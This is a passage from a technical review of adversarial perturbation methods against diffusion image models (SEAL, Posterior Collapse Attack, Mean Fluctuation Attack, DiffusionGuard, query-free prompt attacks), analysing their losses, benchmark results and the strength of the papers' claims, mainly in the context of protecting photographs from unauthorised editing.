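| SDS(−) | 29.9 | 0% | 0.62 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 34.5 | 32% | 0.35 |
| Mist | 28.6 | 12% | 0.22 |
| SEAL | 41.1 | 93% | 0.11 |

SEAL protected the photographs best and changed them least. Its protection depended on choosing the right pixels. With randomly chosen pixels and the same loss, the identity score in the smaller CelebA-HQ test was 0.68, close to that of unprotected photographs.

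However, raising the variance doesn't always turn the output into noise, and the result depends on the prompt. For "a dslr portrait of sks person", only 33% of the pictures generated on VGGFace2 had no detectable face. An identity score of 0.15 indicates that the faces in the rest rarely resembled the person.

SEAL also remained fairly effective when the imitator had some clean photographs. On CelebA-HQ, 69% of the generated pictures had no detectable face when half of the training photographs were protected, and 33% when a quarter were. Anti-DreamBooth had reached only 8% with one of four photographs perturbed, though that test used a different dataset, VGGFace2.

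### Transfer, speed and memory

In their slides, Yang, Wang and colleagues list transfers from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 Dev. The protector computes the perturbation on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the imitator fine-tunes one of the other models. They describe the transfer as strong in their abstract. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 Dev use diffusion transformers instead of a UNet, but the transfer of an encoder-only attack depends more on how similarly the models' encoders respond to the same perturbation.

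According to the slides, the attack is also over 30 times faster than state-of-the-art methods and needs less than 4.5 GB of graphics memory. The slides don't list the methods used for comparison, and the speeds of possible candidates differ widely. On one A100 graphics processor, Yang, Li and colleagues needed about 420 seconds to protect four photographs with Anti-DreamBooth, 120 seconds with Mist and 70 seconds with SEAL. An attack 30 times faster than Anti-DreamBooth would take 14 seconds for the four photographs, which seems plausible for a short run on the encoder alone. To be 30 times faster than Mist, it would have to finish in 4 seconds.

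The memory figure is also lower than other figures for encoder attacks. SEAL used about 9 GB, and Xue and colleagues measured 8 GB for PhotoGuard's encoder attack. Lower numerical precision or smaller batches could explain the difference.

All of these attacks work only if the imitator's software uses the VAE encoder. Some personalization tools, such as IP-Adapter FaceID, need no fine-tuning and get the person's identity from a separate face-recognition network. Yang, Li and colleagues note that SEAL and other protections aimed at the VAE encoder have no effect on these tools.

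## The Posterior Collapse Attack

The Posterior Collapse Attack (PCA, unrelated to principal component analysis) uses the encoder's mean and variance outputs in a single loss, which measures how far the encoder's distribution for a picture lies from a chosen Gaussian. The protector can lower this loss to remove information about the picture from the latent code, or raise it to push the code into a region the denoiser wasn't trained on.

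Guo and colleagues posted the first preprint in August 2024 and a fourth version in November 2025. The journal version, *A Gray-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse* (2025), appeared online a week later in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*. The detailed tables come from an earlier version of the preprint, so the journal's numbers may differ.

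### Posterior collapse in training

A VAE learns by reducing the sum of two costs:

$$L(x) = -\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\ln p(x|z)\right] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\right)$$

The VAE's training loss has two terms. The first measures how poorly the decoder reconstructs an image from its latent code. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution and a standard normal distribution. An encoder can reduce the second term to zero by giving every image a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in every dimension. The code is then noise that contains no information about the image, a failure called posterior collapse.

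Guo and colleagues attribute posterior collapse to the second loss term outweighing the first. *The Usual Suspects?*, a theoretical paper on VAEs, disputes that this is the whole cause and attributes the collapse at least partly to bad local minima in the loss of deep autoencoders. It proves that even slightly nonlinear decoders can have such minima. Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, trace the collapse in linear models to a competition between the likelihood and the prior's regularization of the mean.

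The attack works the same way whichever explanation is right, because it changes only the image, not the encoder's weights. It also doesn't need an encoder that collapsed during training. Stable Diffusion's encoder is unlikely to have collapsed this way, because the second loss term has so little weight in its training. The attack is designed to make an encoder that normally works well produce the kind of uninformative code that a collapsed encoder would.

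### The loss and its target variance

The protector first chooses a target distribution with a mean of 0 and the same variance $v$ in every dimension. For two Gaussians in $d$ dimensions, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathcal{N}_1\|\mathcal{N}_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\ln\frac{|\Sigma_2|}{|\Sigma_1|} - d + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_2^{-1}\Sigma_1) + (\mu_2-\mu_1)^{\top}\Sigma_2^{-1}(\mu_2-\mu_1)\right]$$

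Here $\mathcal{N}_1$ is the encoder's distribution and $\mathcal{N}_2$ the target. Both covariance matrices are diagonal, so each determinant is a product of variances and its logarithm is a sum. With $\mu_2 = 0$ and $\Sigma_2 = vI$, the formula becomes

$$L_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2}{v} - 1 + \ln\frac{v}{\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

The protector runs PGD on this loss, backpropagating only through the encoder. The loss is an exact formula in $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$, so the attack doesn't need to sample a random latent code. It also doesn't need a target image, because the target distribution is the same for every input.

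Consider one latent dimension with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.0001, which means a standard deviation of 0.01. The choice of $v$ changes both the loss and the way it responds to the encoder's outputs:

| Quantity | $v = 1$ | $v = 10^{-8}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 4.6 | 5 × 10⁷ |
| Derivative with respect to the mean, $\mu/v$ | 1 | 10⁸ |
| Derivative with respect to the standard deviation, $\sigma/v - 1/\sigma$ | −100 | 10⁶ |

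PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so what counts is the balance between the two derivatives and whether they are positive or negative.

### Minimizing with a target variance near zero

The main version of the attack, PCA−, minimizes the loss with $v = 10^{-8}$. Guo and colleagues call the intended result concentration collapse, in which the encoder gives every protected picture nearly the same code, close to zero and with almost no variance.

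In the worked example, lowering the mean from 1 to 0.9 reduces the loss by 9.5 million. Halving the variance reduces it by only about 2,500. The encoder's standard deviation may respond more strongly to pixel changes than its mean does; by Qiu and colleagues' estimates, about eight times as strongly in Stable Diffusion 1. But the loss is a hundred times more sensitive to the mean here, so the mean still largely determines which way each pixel moves. The attack is then approximately

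$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta}\; \|\mu(x+\delta)\|_2^2$$

The constant factor $1/(2v)$ drops out because it doesn't affect the sign. This is a latent-distance attack like PhotoGuard's, with an all-zero code as the target instead of the code of a grey image. The variance term adds little, since a code drawn with a standard deviation of 0.01 is almost equal to its mean.

Minimizing with $v = 1$ would imitate posterior collapse more literally, because the target is then the standard normal distribution from VAE training. In the example, the derivative with respect to the standard deviation becomes negative, so PGD pushes the variance up and the mean toward zero. Guo and colleagues found this version weaker. With an empty prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the edits had an LPIPS of 0.593 and an FID of 124.3, compared with 0.619 and 139.1 for $v = 10^{-8}$.

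They write that the smaller target variance did better on all five of their measures. But in their table, SSIM rose from 0.430 to 0.444, which indicates a weaker attack, and it also rose for each of the other four prompts. The smaller variance did better on the other four measures throughout, so the version that resembles true posterior collapse less is probably the stronger attack.

The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. Guo and colleagues use the order from VAE training and say that it disrupts images more than the opposite order, though their tables don't compare the two. They attribute the advantage to steeper gradients. But steeper gradients can't explain an advantage under PGD, and the training order doesn't have steeper gradients when variances are small. At $v = 1$ in the example, the derivative with respect to the mean is 1 for the training order and 10,000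 for the opposite order. The difference could instead come from how the variance affects each divergence. With the opposite order, the best variance for a given mean is $v + \mu^2$, so PGD would push the variance up wherever the mean is still far from zero.

### Maximizing with a target variance of one

The second version, PCA+, maximizes the loss with $v = 1$. Guo and colleagues expect this to drive the variances and the means' distance from zero toward infinity, spreading the encoder's distribution over the whole latent space. They call this diffusion collapse.

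For the mean, the direction is right. The derivative is $\mu$ itself, so gradient ascent raises a mean of 1 and lowers a mean of −1, as far as the perturbation budget allows. For the variance, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\partial \sigma_i^2} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

This is negative for every variance below 1. At 0.0001 it is about −5,000, so gradient ascent pushes the variance down, toward zero.

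The loss grows without limit as the variance approaches either zero or infinity, and is lowest at a variance of 1. In the example, the variance would have to rise from 0.0001 past 1, where the loss is only 0.5, and reach about 11.7 before the loss exceeded its starting value of 4.6. PGD follows the local slope, which points toward a smaller variance. Some variances may still rise, because each pixel affects many latent numbers at once and the mean also affects the gradient. Yang, Wang and colleagues get variance growth by rewarding it directly.

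Comparing target variances also suggests that variance growth isn't what makes PCA+ work. In the worked example, maximizing with $v = 10^{-8}$ increases the variance, while maximizing with $v = 1$ decreases it. Yet Guo and colleagues got almost the same edits with both settings. For the empty prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the PSNR between edit and original was 18.86 with $v = 10^{-8}$ and 18.85 with $v = 1$, and the LPIPS was 0.529 and 0.535, respectively. These results are consistent with PCA+ working mainly by moving the means away from zero.

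Guo and colleagues think that the denoiser responds to such unfamiliar codes by moving them back toward codes it knows. The output then stays close to the source picture, with a watermark-like pattern over it. They therefore judge PCA+ by comparing the edit of the protected picture with the original. These are their results for the empty prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where a higher PSNR and SSIM and a lower FID and LPIPS mean that the output stayed closer to the original:

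| Protection | PSNR | FID | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.09 | 55.0 | 0.591 | 0.395 |
| PCA+ | 18.85 | 109.0 | 0.442 | 0.535 |
| Xue and colleagues' shortcut | 17.15 | 172.5 | 0.294 | 0.569 |
| AdvDM | 16.93 | 172.1 | 0.275 | 0.578 |
| PhotoGuard | 15.83 | 179.4 | 0.317 | 0.634 |
| PCA− | 15.84 | 165.8 | 0.299 | 0.687 |

PCA+ scored better than the other protections on these four measures for all five prompts. But the unprotected picture scored even better, so a good score could mean either that an attack blocks an edit or that it has little effect. When Guo and colleagues instead compared the protected edits with the clean edits, PCA+ changed the result less than any other method on the same four measures.

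The best evidence for PCA+ is an example with the prompt "add some snow", where PCA+ kept the snow out of the picture and the other methods did not. Guo and colleagues don't count how often this happened, and they don't score either version on how well the edit follows the prompt.

### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5

For their main experiment, Guo and colleagues used 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, resized to 512 by 512 pixels. They computed the PCA− perturbations on the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and edited the protected pictures with versions 1.4 and 1.5. Every method had a budget of 16/255 and 40 steps. All edits used the same random seed.

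They edited each picture with five prompts: an empty one, a caption that the captioning model BLIP wrote for the clean picture, "add some snow", "apply sunset lighting" and "make it like a watercolor painting". The competing methods were AdvDM, PhotoGuard, Mist and the shortcut by Xue and colleagues. Each cell in the table gives the score for PCA− on Stable Diffusion 1.4, followed by the best competing score on that measure. The scores compare the edit of the protected picture with the edit of the clean one.

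| Prompt | PSNR (lower is stronger) | FID (higher is stronger) | SSIM (lower is stronger) | LPIPS (higher is stronger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 18.02 / 18.49 | 139.1 / 155.6 | 0.444 / 0.442 | 0.619 / 0.565 |
| Caption | 16.74 / 17.32 | 70.6 / 99.8 | 0.434 / 0.423 | 0.601 / 0.559 |
| Snow | 16.71 / 17.26 | 156.5 / 144.6 | 0.423 / 0.429 | 0.620 / 0.573 |
| Sunset | 17.61 / 17.87 | 116.5 / 150.9 | 0.400 / 0.405 | 0.636 / 0.582 |
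| Watercolour | 16.81 / 17.77 | 134.7 / 162.6 | 0.457 / 0.409 | 0.603 / 0.546 |

PCA− led on PSNR, LPIPS and ACDM, a measure of colour differences that Guo and several co-authors had introduced in earlier work, for every prompt. It led on SSIM only for the snow and sunset prompts, and on FID only for snow. Its FID was the weakest of the five methods for the empty prompt, the caption and the sunset. The rankings on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were the same. Guo and colleagues describe these results as state of the art, which is fair for PSNR, LPIPS and ACDM but not for FID.

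LPIPS compares the edits pair by pair, whereas FID compares whole sets. If the attack removes the original content and the denoiser replaces it with a different but realistic picture, LPIPS will be high and FID may still be low. The results for the caption prompt fit this explanation. The caption names the subject, so a denoiser with a damaged code can still generate a new picture of the same kind of subject. With the caption, the FID for PCA− was about half its value with the empty prompt, while LPIPS hardly changed.

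Whether this counts as protection depends on what the owner wants. An owner who wants to keep the people and objects in a photograph out of the edit may be satisfied if the edit shows different people and objects, while one who wants the edit to look obviously broken would prefer a high FID. The published examples also include broken edits. In one, PCA− turned a pineapple into rubble, meaningless patterns and unrelated objects such as trees, while the other methods left it recognizable.

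The journal version calls the protection "prompt-invariant" because the encoder processes the picture before the text has any effect. The term describes how the protector computes the perturbation, but the perturbation's effect still depends on the editor's prompt, as the preprint's FID values of 71 to 156 show.

### How fair the comparison was

Guo and colleagues ran the competing methods using code published by Xue's group, with its default settings except for the number of steps. To match the other methods, they used the version of the shortcut that raises the noise-prediction loss rather than the one that did best in Xue's survey. PhotoGuard ran for 40 steps instead of the 200 that Salman and colleagues used. The main tables lack a random-noise baseline.

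PhotoGuard is the most informative competitor because its encoder attack needs the same access as PCA. Guo and colleagues list PhotoGuard among the methods that require more than the encoder, but the 8 GB of memory they report for it matches the encoder attack, not the much more demanding diffusion attack.

If minimizing PCA's loss mostly pulls the mean toward zero, PCA and PhotoGuard differ mainly in their targets. Mist, which also pulls the latent code toward a target, scored within 0.006 of PhotoGuard on LPIPS for every prompt, while PCA− was about 0.04 to 0.06 ahead of both. An all-zero target may simply work better than the targets in Xue's code. Running PhotoGuard with an all-zero target would test this directly, but Guo and colleagues don't report doing so.

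PCA− also needs few steps. After only 10, its LPIPS on Stable Diffusion 1.4 was already higher than PhotoGuard's after 40 for every prompt except the caption. By PSNR, however, PhotoGuard was still ahead or level. More steps continued to help:

| Steps of PCA−, empty prompt | PSNR | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.25 | 120.5 | 0.574 |
| 20 | 18.52 | 132.3 | 0.601 |
| 40 | 18.02 | 139.1 | 0.619 |

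The gains from adding steps were shrinking but hadn't stopped at 40 steps. A step size of 2/255 worked slightly better overall than 1/255 or 4/255. For the empty prompt, the three step sizes differed by only 0.013 on LPIPS, so the step size doesn't need careful tuning.

### How far the latent code collapses

Like Xue and colleagues, Guo's group also encoded the protected pictures and decoded them again without running the denoiser.

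| Picture | PSNR after decoding | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 29.11 | 3.7 | 0.102 |
| Shortcut | 24.27 | 26.0 | 0.432 |
| AdvDM | 24.50 | 28.0 | 0.450 |
| Mist | 22.70 | 62.3 | 0.555 |
| PhotoGuard | 22.67 | 63.6 | 0.555 |
| PCA− | 21.64 | 72.5 | 0.584 |

PCA− damaged the reconstructions most by all these measures, even though it uses nothing from the decoder. The methods also rank in the same order by LPIPS here as for edits with the empty prompt. A protector could therefore use a quick encode-and-decode test to roughly estimate a perturbation's strength against light edits, at least when the editor uses the same autoencoder.

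The reconstructions also indicate that the code is far from fully collapsed. If every picture had an all-zero code, the decoder would return the same image each time. Suppose that image were a uniform grey at the average brightness of the original picture, whose pixel values had a standard deviation of a quarter of the full range. The PSNR would then be about 12 decibels. The measured PSNR is 21.6 decibels, much closer to the 24 or so that a maximal 16/255 perturbation gives on its own. Much of the original picture apparently survives in the code, so "collapse" describes the attack's target better than its result within this budget.

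It is unclear how well the attack withstands the noise added in stronger edits. When Guo and colleagues edited clean pictures with an empty prompt, the results differed from the originals by an average LPIPS of only 0.395, which suggests these edits preserved much of the source.

### Time, memory and access

The encoder's 34.2 million parameters are 3.39% of the model, compared with 85.41% for the UNet. Guo and colleagues timed the attack at 40 steps on an RTX 3090, a graphics card for consumers, with pictures of 512 by 512 pixels:

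| Method | Seconds per picture | Graphics memory |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 5.9 | 6.7 GB |
| Shortcut | 8.5 | 8 GB |
| PhotoGuard | 13.7 | 8 GB |
| Mist | 22.2 | 16 GB |
| AdvDM | 22.6 | 16 GB |

AdvDM and Mist, the two slowest methods, take longer than PCA because they also backpropagate through the denoiser. PhotoGuard's encoder attack was slower than PCA too, even though both need one forward and one backward pass through the same encoder per step and PhotoGuard's loss is no harder to compute. It was even slower than the shortcut, which also runs the denoiser forward. The difference between PCA and PhotoGuard therefore probably comes from their code rather than their losses.

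PCA needs much more time and memory at higher resolutions. At 256 by 256 pixels, it took 1.6 seconds and 3.4 GB; at 1,024 by 1,024, it took 24.7 seconds and 22.3 GB, almost all of the card's 24 GB. Guo and colleagues say that running time grows more slowly than the number of pixels, though the difference is slight, since 16 times as many pixels took about 15 times as long. From 512 by 512 to 1,024 by 1,024, time grew slightly faster than the number of pixels, rising by a factor of 4.2 for four times as many. Someone protecting a high-resolution photograph on an ordinary laptop would need to shrink it, process it in parts or run the attack much more slowly on the CPU.

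### The surrogate test and transfer

A protector who doesn't know which model the editor will use has to compute the perturbation on a surrogate encoder. To test whether the choice matters, Guo and colleagues attacked the encoders of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 separately and tried each set of perturbations on both models. The scores were nearly the same. For the empty prompt on version 1.4, LPIPS was 0.6186 with perturbations from the 1.4 encoder and 0.6188 with those from the 1.5 encoder, and PSNR was 18.02 with both. Guo and colleagues conclude that the weakness is inherent in the structure of VAEs and that an attacker doesn't need the target model's exact encoder.

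This conclusion requires the two encoders to differ, and they probably don't. *Improved Autoencoders*, a download page for Stable Diffusion's autoencoders, lists two later versions under the heading "Decoder Finetuning" and says both started from the original autoencoder, kl-f8. This is only indirect evidence about Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, but it suggests that both models use the original encoder. If so, the test ran the same attack twice, and the tiny differences could come from numerical variation. Two different encoders would be unlikely to produce such similar results across five prompts.

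The same problem may affect the transfer test on Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose VAE Guo and colleagues describe as essentially a fine-tuned version of the one in 1.5. If the fine-tuning changed only the decoder, 2.0 uses the same encoder the protector attacked, and the test shows transfer only to a new denoiser and a higher resolution. SDXL, a larger model with a separately trained autoencoder, is a better test of transfer between encoders.

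Guo and colleagues tested both models on the first 100 pictures, at 768 by 768 pixels for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 1,024 by 1,024 for SDXL. PCA achieved a score of 1.0 on all five measures for both. PhotoGuard and Mist did moderately well, and AdvDM and the shortcut did poorly. These scores are relative, because Guo and colleagues averaged each measure over the five prompts and then rescaled it among the five methods:

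$$s = \frac{m - m_{\min}}{m_{\max} - m_{\min}}$$

For measures on which a lower value means a stronger attack, they used $1 - s$. The strongest method always scores 1 and the weakest 0. If the five methods had LPIPS values between 0.400 and 0.404 on SDXL, the best would still score 1, even if every edit looked fine. The scores show that PCA ranked first on SDXL, but not that it spoiled the edits. Showing that would require the original values and a baseline of unprotected or randomly perturbed pictures.

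PCA's FID ranking is also surprising. It ranked first on both unfamiliar models, but on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the encoder it used was probably the right one, its average FID over the five prompts ranked only fourth of five. Higher resolution or a different denoiser could have changed the order, and so could the smaller sample, since FID is unreliable with 100 pictures.

The preprint claims "strong transferability" across architectures. The journal version's abstract claims only "adequate transferability" and limits the claim to latent diffusion models that use a VAE.

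## Attacks that use predicted noise or the text encoder

The Posterior Collapse Attack does not use the UNet because it targets only the image encoder. Two other kinds of attack also require no knowledge of the UNet's layers. The Mean Fluctuation Attack perturbs an image so that the UNet predicts the wrong noise, which requires access to the UNet's weights. A query-free attack on Stable Diffusion works without those weights by perturbing the prompt so that the text encoder produces the wrong vectors.

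### Shifting the average of the predicted noise

*Step Vulnerability Guided Mean Fluctuation Adversarial Attack against Conditional Diffusion Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Mean Fluctuation Attack (MFA) for models that receive a source image at every denoising step, such as those for inpainting and super-resolution (enlarging a low-resolution picture). The paper contrasts MFA with "embedding attacks", which push an encoder's output or the UNet's internal features away from their clean values and make little use of the denoising process.

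MFA builds on an observation about the random noise from which generation starts. This noise normally has a mean of zero. When Yu and colleagues shifted the mean by 10% (presumably of the standard deviation), the model produced a blank image without texture. A protector can't change the starting noise, because the editor's software draws it. MFA instead perturbs the source image so that the predicted noise has a mean far from zero:

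$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta} \; \mathbb{E}_{t,\,z_t}\left[\, \| m\left(\varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, x+\delta)\right) \| \,\right]$$

Here $m$ averages the numbers in the predicted noise. Each denoising step subtracts a multiple of this prediction from the latent code, so a prediction that is slightly too high everywhere makes the whole code slightly too low. Errors in the same direction accumulate over many steps. A hundred errors of 0.01 in one direction add up to 1, while a hundred such errors with random signs typically add up to about 0.1 in either direction. In the published examples, MFA turned the inpainted regions purple.

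Kwon and colleagues had argued that shifting the predicted noise at every step barely changes the final image, because the prediction enters the denoising formula in two places and the two effects nearly cancel. Yu, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DADet* by comparing adversarial errors with random errors of the same size. The adversarial errors moved the image being denoised much further. At step 400 of 1,000, their accumulated change still had a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the change at the start of denoising, compared with 0.28 for random errors. The cancellation argument therefore seems to hold for random errors but not for errors that keep pushing the image in the same direction.

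This consistency also makes the perturbation easy to detect. DADet runs two denoising steps from several starting noises and checks the clean picture the model predicts each time. For a perturbed source image, the predictions differ from the source but closely resemble one another. When the model produced variations of a picture, DADet detected every MFA image at the larger of two budgets, with a precision of 98%. On Stable Diffusion inpainting at the smaller budget, it detected 88% with a precision of 89%. Detection doesn't repair the picture, though, and the similar predictions suggest that an editor would gain little by trying another seed.

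### Which timesteps are vulnerable

Like AdvDM, the basic version of MFA draws a random timestep for each PGD step. Yu and colleagues argue that some timesteps are much better targets than others, for three reasons.

- Errors made early in denoising grow. An error $\xi$ in the code at step $i$ changes the final code by $\xi/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}$ if nothing later corrects it. When $\bar\alpha_i$ is 0.01, the error grows tenfold.
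- The prediction is harder to disturb when the code is almost pure noise, because the denoiser then has an easy task. In their measurements on an inpainting model, the effect of an attack fell roughly in a straight line, $S(t) = 1 - 0.8\,t/T$, where $T$ is the number of the noisiest step.
- A perturbation computed at one step works best at nearby steps. They fitted this with $r(t,i) = 1/(1+e^{-2.08+9.2|t-i|/T})$, where $t$ is the attacked step and $i$ the affected one.

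Together these give a vulnerability score for each timestep:

$$v(t) = S(t) \sum_{i=1}^{T} \frac{1-\alpha_i}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i\,(1-\bar\alpha_i)}}\; r(t,i)$$

The fraction combines the growth of errors with the weight that each denoising step gives to the predicted noise. For a single affected step, step 900 of 1,000, the product $S(t)\,r(t,900)$ is 0.15 when the protector attacks step 1,000, 0.27 for step 800 and 0.10 for step 500. The product is lower for step 1,000 than for step 800 because step 1,000 is too stable, even though it is close enough to step 900. It is lowest for step 500 because that step is too far away.

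Yu and colleagues then attacked individual timesteps of three models, using 1,000 images for each. All three were most vulnerable at about $0.8T$, including a super-resolution model with 2,000 steps instead of 1,000. Denoising runs from $T$ down to zero, so this point comes a fifth of the way in, although Yu and colleagues place it in the "latter stage" of the process.

Two versions of the attack use the score. MFA-VT draws timesteps with a probability proportional to $v(t)$, while MFA-MVS always attacks the most vulnerable timestep. The table shows results with a budget of 8/255 and 70 iterations. The inpainting test used 2,000 photographs of places with thick masks, and the super-resolution test used 1,000 ImageNet pictures.

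| Attack | Inpainting, FID (higher is stronger) | Inpainting, PSNR (lower is stronger) | Super-resolution, PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 22.0 | 20.4 |
| Embedding attack | 17.1 | 21.3 | 20.2 |
| AdvDM | 18.4 | 14.3 | 19.5 |
| AdvDM, most vulnerable step | 22.9 | 13.1 | 18.9 |
| MFA | 33.4 | 12.9 | 17.4 |
| MFA-VT | 44.9 | 12.1 | 16.9 |
| MFA-MVS | 52.5 | 11.8 | 16.3 |

Choosing the timestep improved both AdvDM and MFA, so the benefit doesn't depend on MFA's loss. With thick masks, however, all versions of AdvDM and MFA had similar SSIM (0.39 to 0.42). A fixed timestep works better for short runs, but after 1,000 iterations MFA-VT did better, with an FID of 63.4 against 59.2 for the fixed timestep.

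The embedding attack did poorly here, but this is weak evidence about PhotoGuard's encoder attack or PCA. Yu and colleagues describe embedding attacks as simply increasing the distance from the clean embedding, and untargeted attacks of this kind were also weak on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The inpainting model took only a picture and a mask, so the test didn't measure how MFA affects text-prompted edits.

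### Other early-step attacks

*DiffusionGuard* also attacks the predicted noise but uses only the very first denoising step. Its developers noticed that inpainting models produce fine details such as facial features at that step, whereas ordinary text-to-image models start with a rough outline. They think this happens because fine-tuning teaches inpainting models to copy the part of the picture that the user wants to keep. The attack maximizes the squared length of the predicted noise:

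$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta} \; \| \varepsilon_\theta(z_T, T, \tau(c), M, x+\delta) \|_2^2$$

$M$ is the mask. The method varies its outline at random during PGD because the editor may draw a different one. This loss can change when MFA's loss does not. For example, if the prediction for two latent numbers goes from (1, −1) to (2, −2), the mean stays at zero but the squared length rises from 2 to 8. The paper's update formula subtracts the gradient step, which would lower the loss, so a reimplementation needs to add it instead.

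The developers tested it on 42 images with ten prompts each. They measured CLIP directional similarity, which is lower when the edit follows the prompt less closely. When the editor used the mask that the perturbation was computed with, similarity fell from 24.4 for unprotected images to 19.0 with their method and 21.2 with PhotoGuard. With four other masks per image, it fell from 24.3 to 21.8 and 23.3, respectively. Both methods therefore lost more than half of their effect when the editor used a different mask.

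*Exploring Adversarial Attacks against Latent Diffusion Model* (2024) restricted AdvDM and Mist to timesteps between 800 and 900. The modified Mist, computed on Stable Diffusion 1.4, produced a higher FID than the other methods tested. *DRIFT* (2026) attacked a robot-control model and found that early steps were also the vulnerable ones there.

These results seem to conflict with *SimAC*'s finding that gradients nearly vanish at large timesteps. The difference may arise partly because the denoiser in MFA and DiffusionGuard receives the source image without added noise, so the factor $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ doesn't shrink the gradient. That doesn't explain the results on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the image enters through the noised code. *SimAC* studied face personalization, so the best timesteps may also depend on what the protector wants to prevent.

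### The access that MFA saves

MFA is a white-box attack. Its loss is measured on the UNet's output, so it needs gradients through the UNet, though Yu and colleagues don't state this requirement outright. As with AdvDM, the protector doesn't need to know which layers the UNet contains or backpropagate through a whole edit.

Dropping the denoiser's Jacobian works as a shortcut for AdvDM but would not work for MFA. MFA's loss is an average, so its derivative is the same for every number in the predicted noise. Passing these equal values straight to the latent code would make PGD raise or lower all the latent numbers together, with almost no information from the denoiser.

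### Five characters in the prompt

Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, attacked the model through its text encoder. Their attacker has the weights of the CLIP text encoder that Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses and needs nothing else from the model. The attacker adds a word of up to five characters to a prompt $c$, choosing it so that the embedding of the new prompt $c'$ points in as different a direction as possible:

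$$\min_{c'} \; \cos\left(\tau(c), \tau(c')\right)$$

"Query-free" means that the attacker never runs the image model to compute the perturbation, whereas an earlier prompt attack needed 10,000 queries to that model. Characters are discrete, so ordinary PGD steps don't apply directly. Zhuang and colleagues tried three search methods: a version of PGD that selects among candidate tokens, a greedy search over characters, and a genetic algorithm that repeatedly mutates the best candidates. The genetic algorithm ran for 50 generations with 20 candidates each, which meant encoding about 1,000 prompts. It doesn't need gradients, so it could use the text encoder as a black box.

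An attack on the text encoder alone has an advantage over one on the image encoder. In an SDEdit-style edit, noise obscures much of the source image's encoding, but the text embeddings reach every denoising step without noise. Guidance also amplifies any error the altered prompt causes.

The untargeted version has no control over what the model draws instead. For a targeted attack, such as removing the man from "a snake and a young man", Zhuang and colleagues first look for the embedding dimensions that represent him:

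1. Have ChatGPT write ten simple scenes that end with "and a young man".
2. Remove those words from each sentence and subtract the embedding of the shortened sentence from that of the full one.
3. Keep each dimension in which the differences agree in sign, and ignore the rest.

They call the remaining dimensions "steerable key dimensions". With $I$ as a list of ones and zeros that marks them, the objective becomes

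$$\min_{c'} \; \cos\left(\tau(c) \odot I,\; \tau(c') \odot I\right)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The paper describes the selection as a majority vote, but its threshold is stricter than that. The signs must sum to more than 9 in absolute value, and with ten sentences only a unanimous vote achieves this. If the signs were random and independent, a dimension would pass with a probability of 1 in 512, so few irrelevant dimensions should get through by chance.

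The table gives average CLIP scores for 20 prompts with ten pictures each. The score measures how closely a picture matches the original prompt for untargeted attacks, or the content the attacker wants to remove for targeted attacks. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| Added characters | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.277 | 0.229 |
| Random | 0.271 | 0.223 |
| Greedy search | 0.255 | 0.204 |
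| PGD | 0.226 | 0.189 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.203 | 0.186 |

Random characters barely affected the pictures, so Stable Diffusion tolerates most meaningless additions. It can be hard to explain why the effective ones work. Adding one string beginning with "E" to "A black bicycle against a brick wall" produced robots, and Zhuang and colleagues suspected a link to the film *WALL-E*. But adding only "E" or "WALLE" left the score close to its original 0.293, while the full string lowered it to 0.217.

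The evidence for precise targeting is weaker. In the published examples, the targeted attack removes a bicycle and keeps the brick wall, but the scores measure only the removed content, so they don't show how often the attack preserves the rest of the scene.

### What each attack can protect

A photographer can apply MFA before posting a picture, and the perturbation then travels with the file. A text attack can't protect a picture, because the person editing it writes the prompt. It works only for someone who can alter the prompt before it reaches the model, for instance by supplying ready-made prompts for others to copy. Even then, a user who notices the odd characters can delete them. Other prompt attacks are meant to get past safety filters, a separate problem from protecting images.

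The two attacks also cause different damage. MFA disrupts the model's use of the source image, so an inpainted region no longer matches its surroundings. The query-free attack leaves image generation intact, so the model can still produce a good image, but of the wrong subject.

### Models with more than one text encoder

Zhuang and colleagues tested only Stable Diffusion 1.4. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to SDXL, which has two CLIP text encoders, one much larger than the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The attack inserts, deletes or replaces characters anywhere in the prompt, and for SDXL it lowers the average similarity across both encoders.

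They also forbid edits that create a new English word. Without this rule, the attack turned "bear" into "beer" and "stop" into "shop". The model then correctly drew what the new prompt described, so these results are not evidence about the encoder's robustness.

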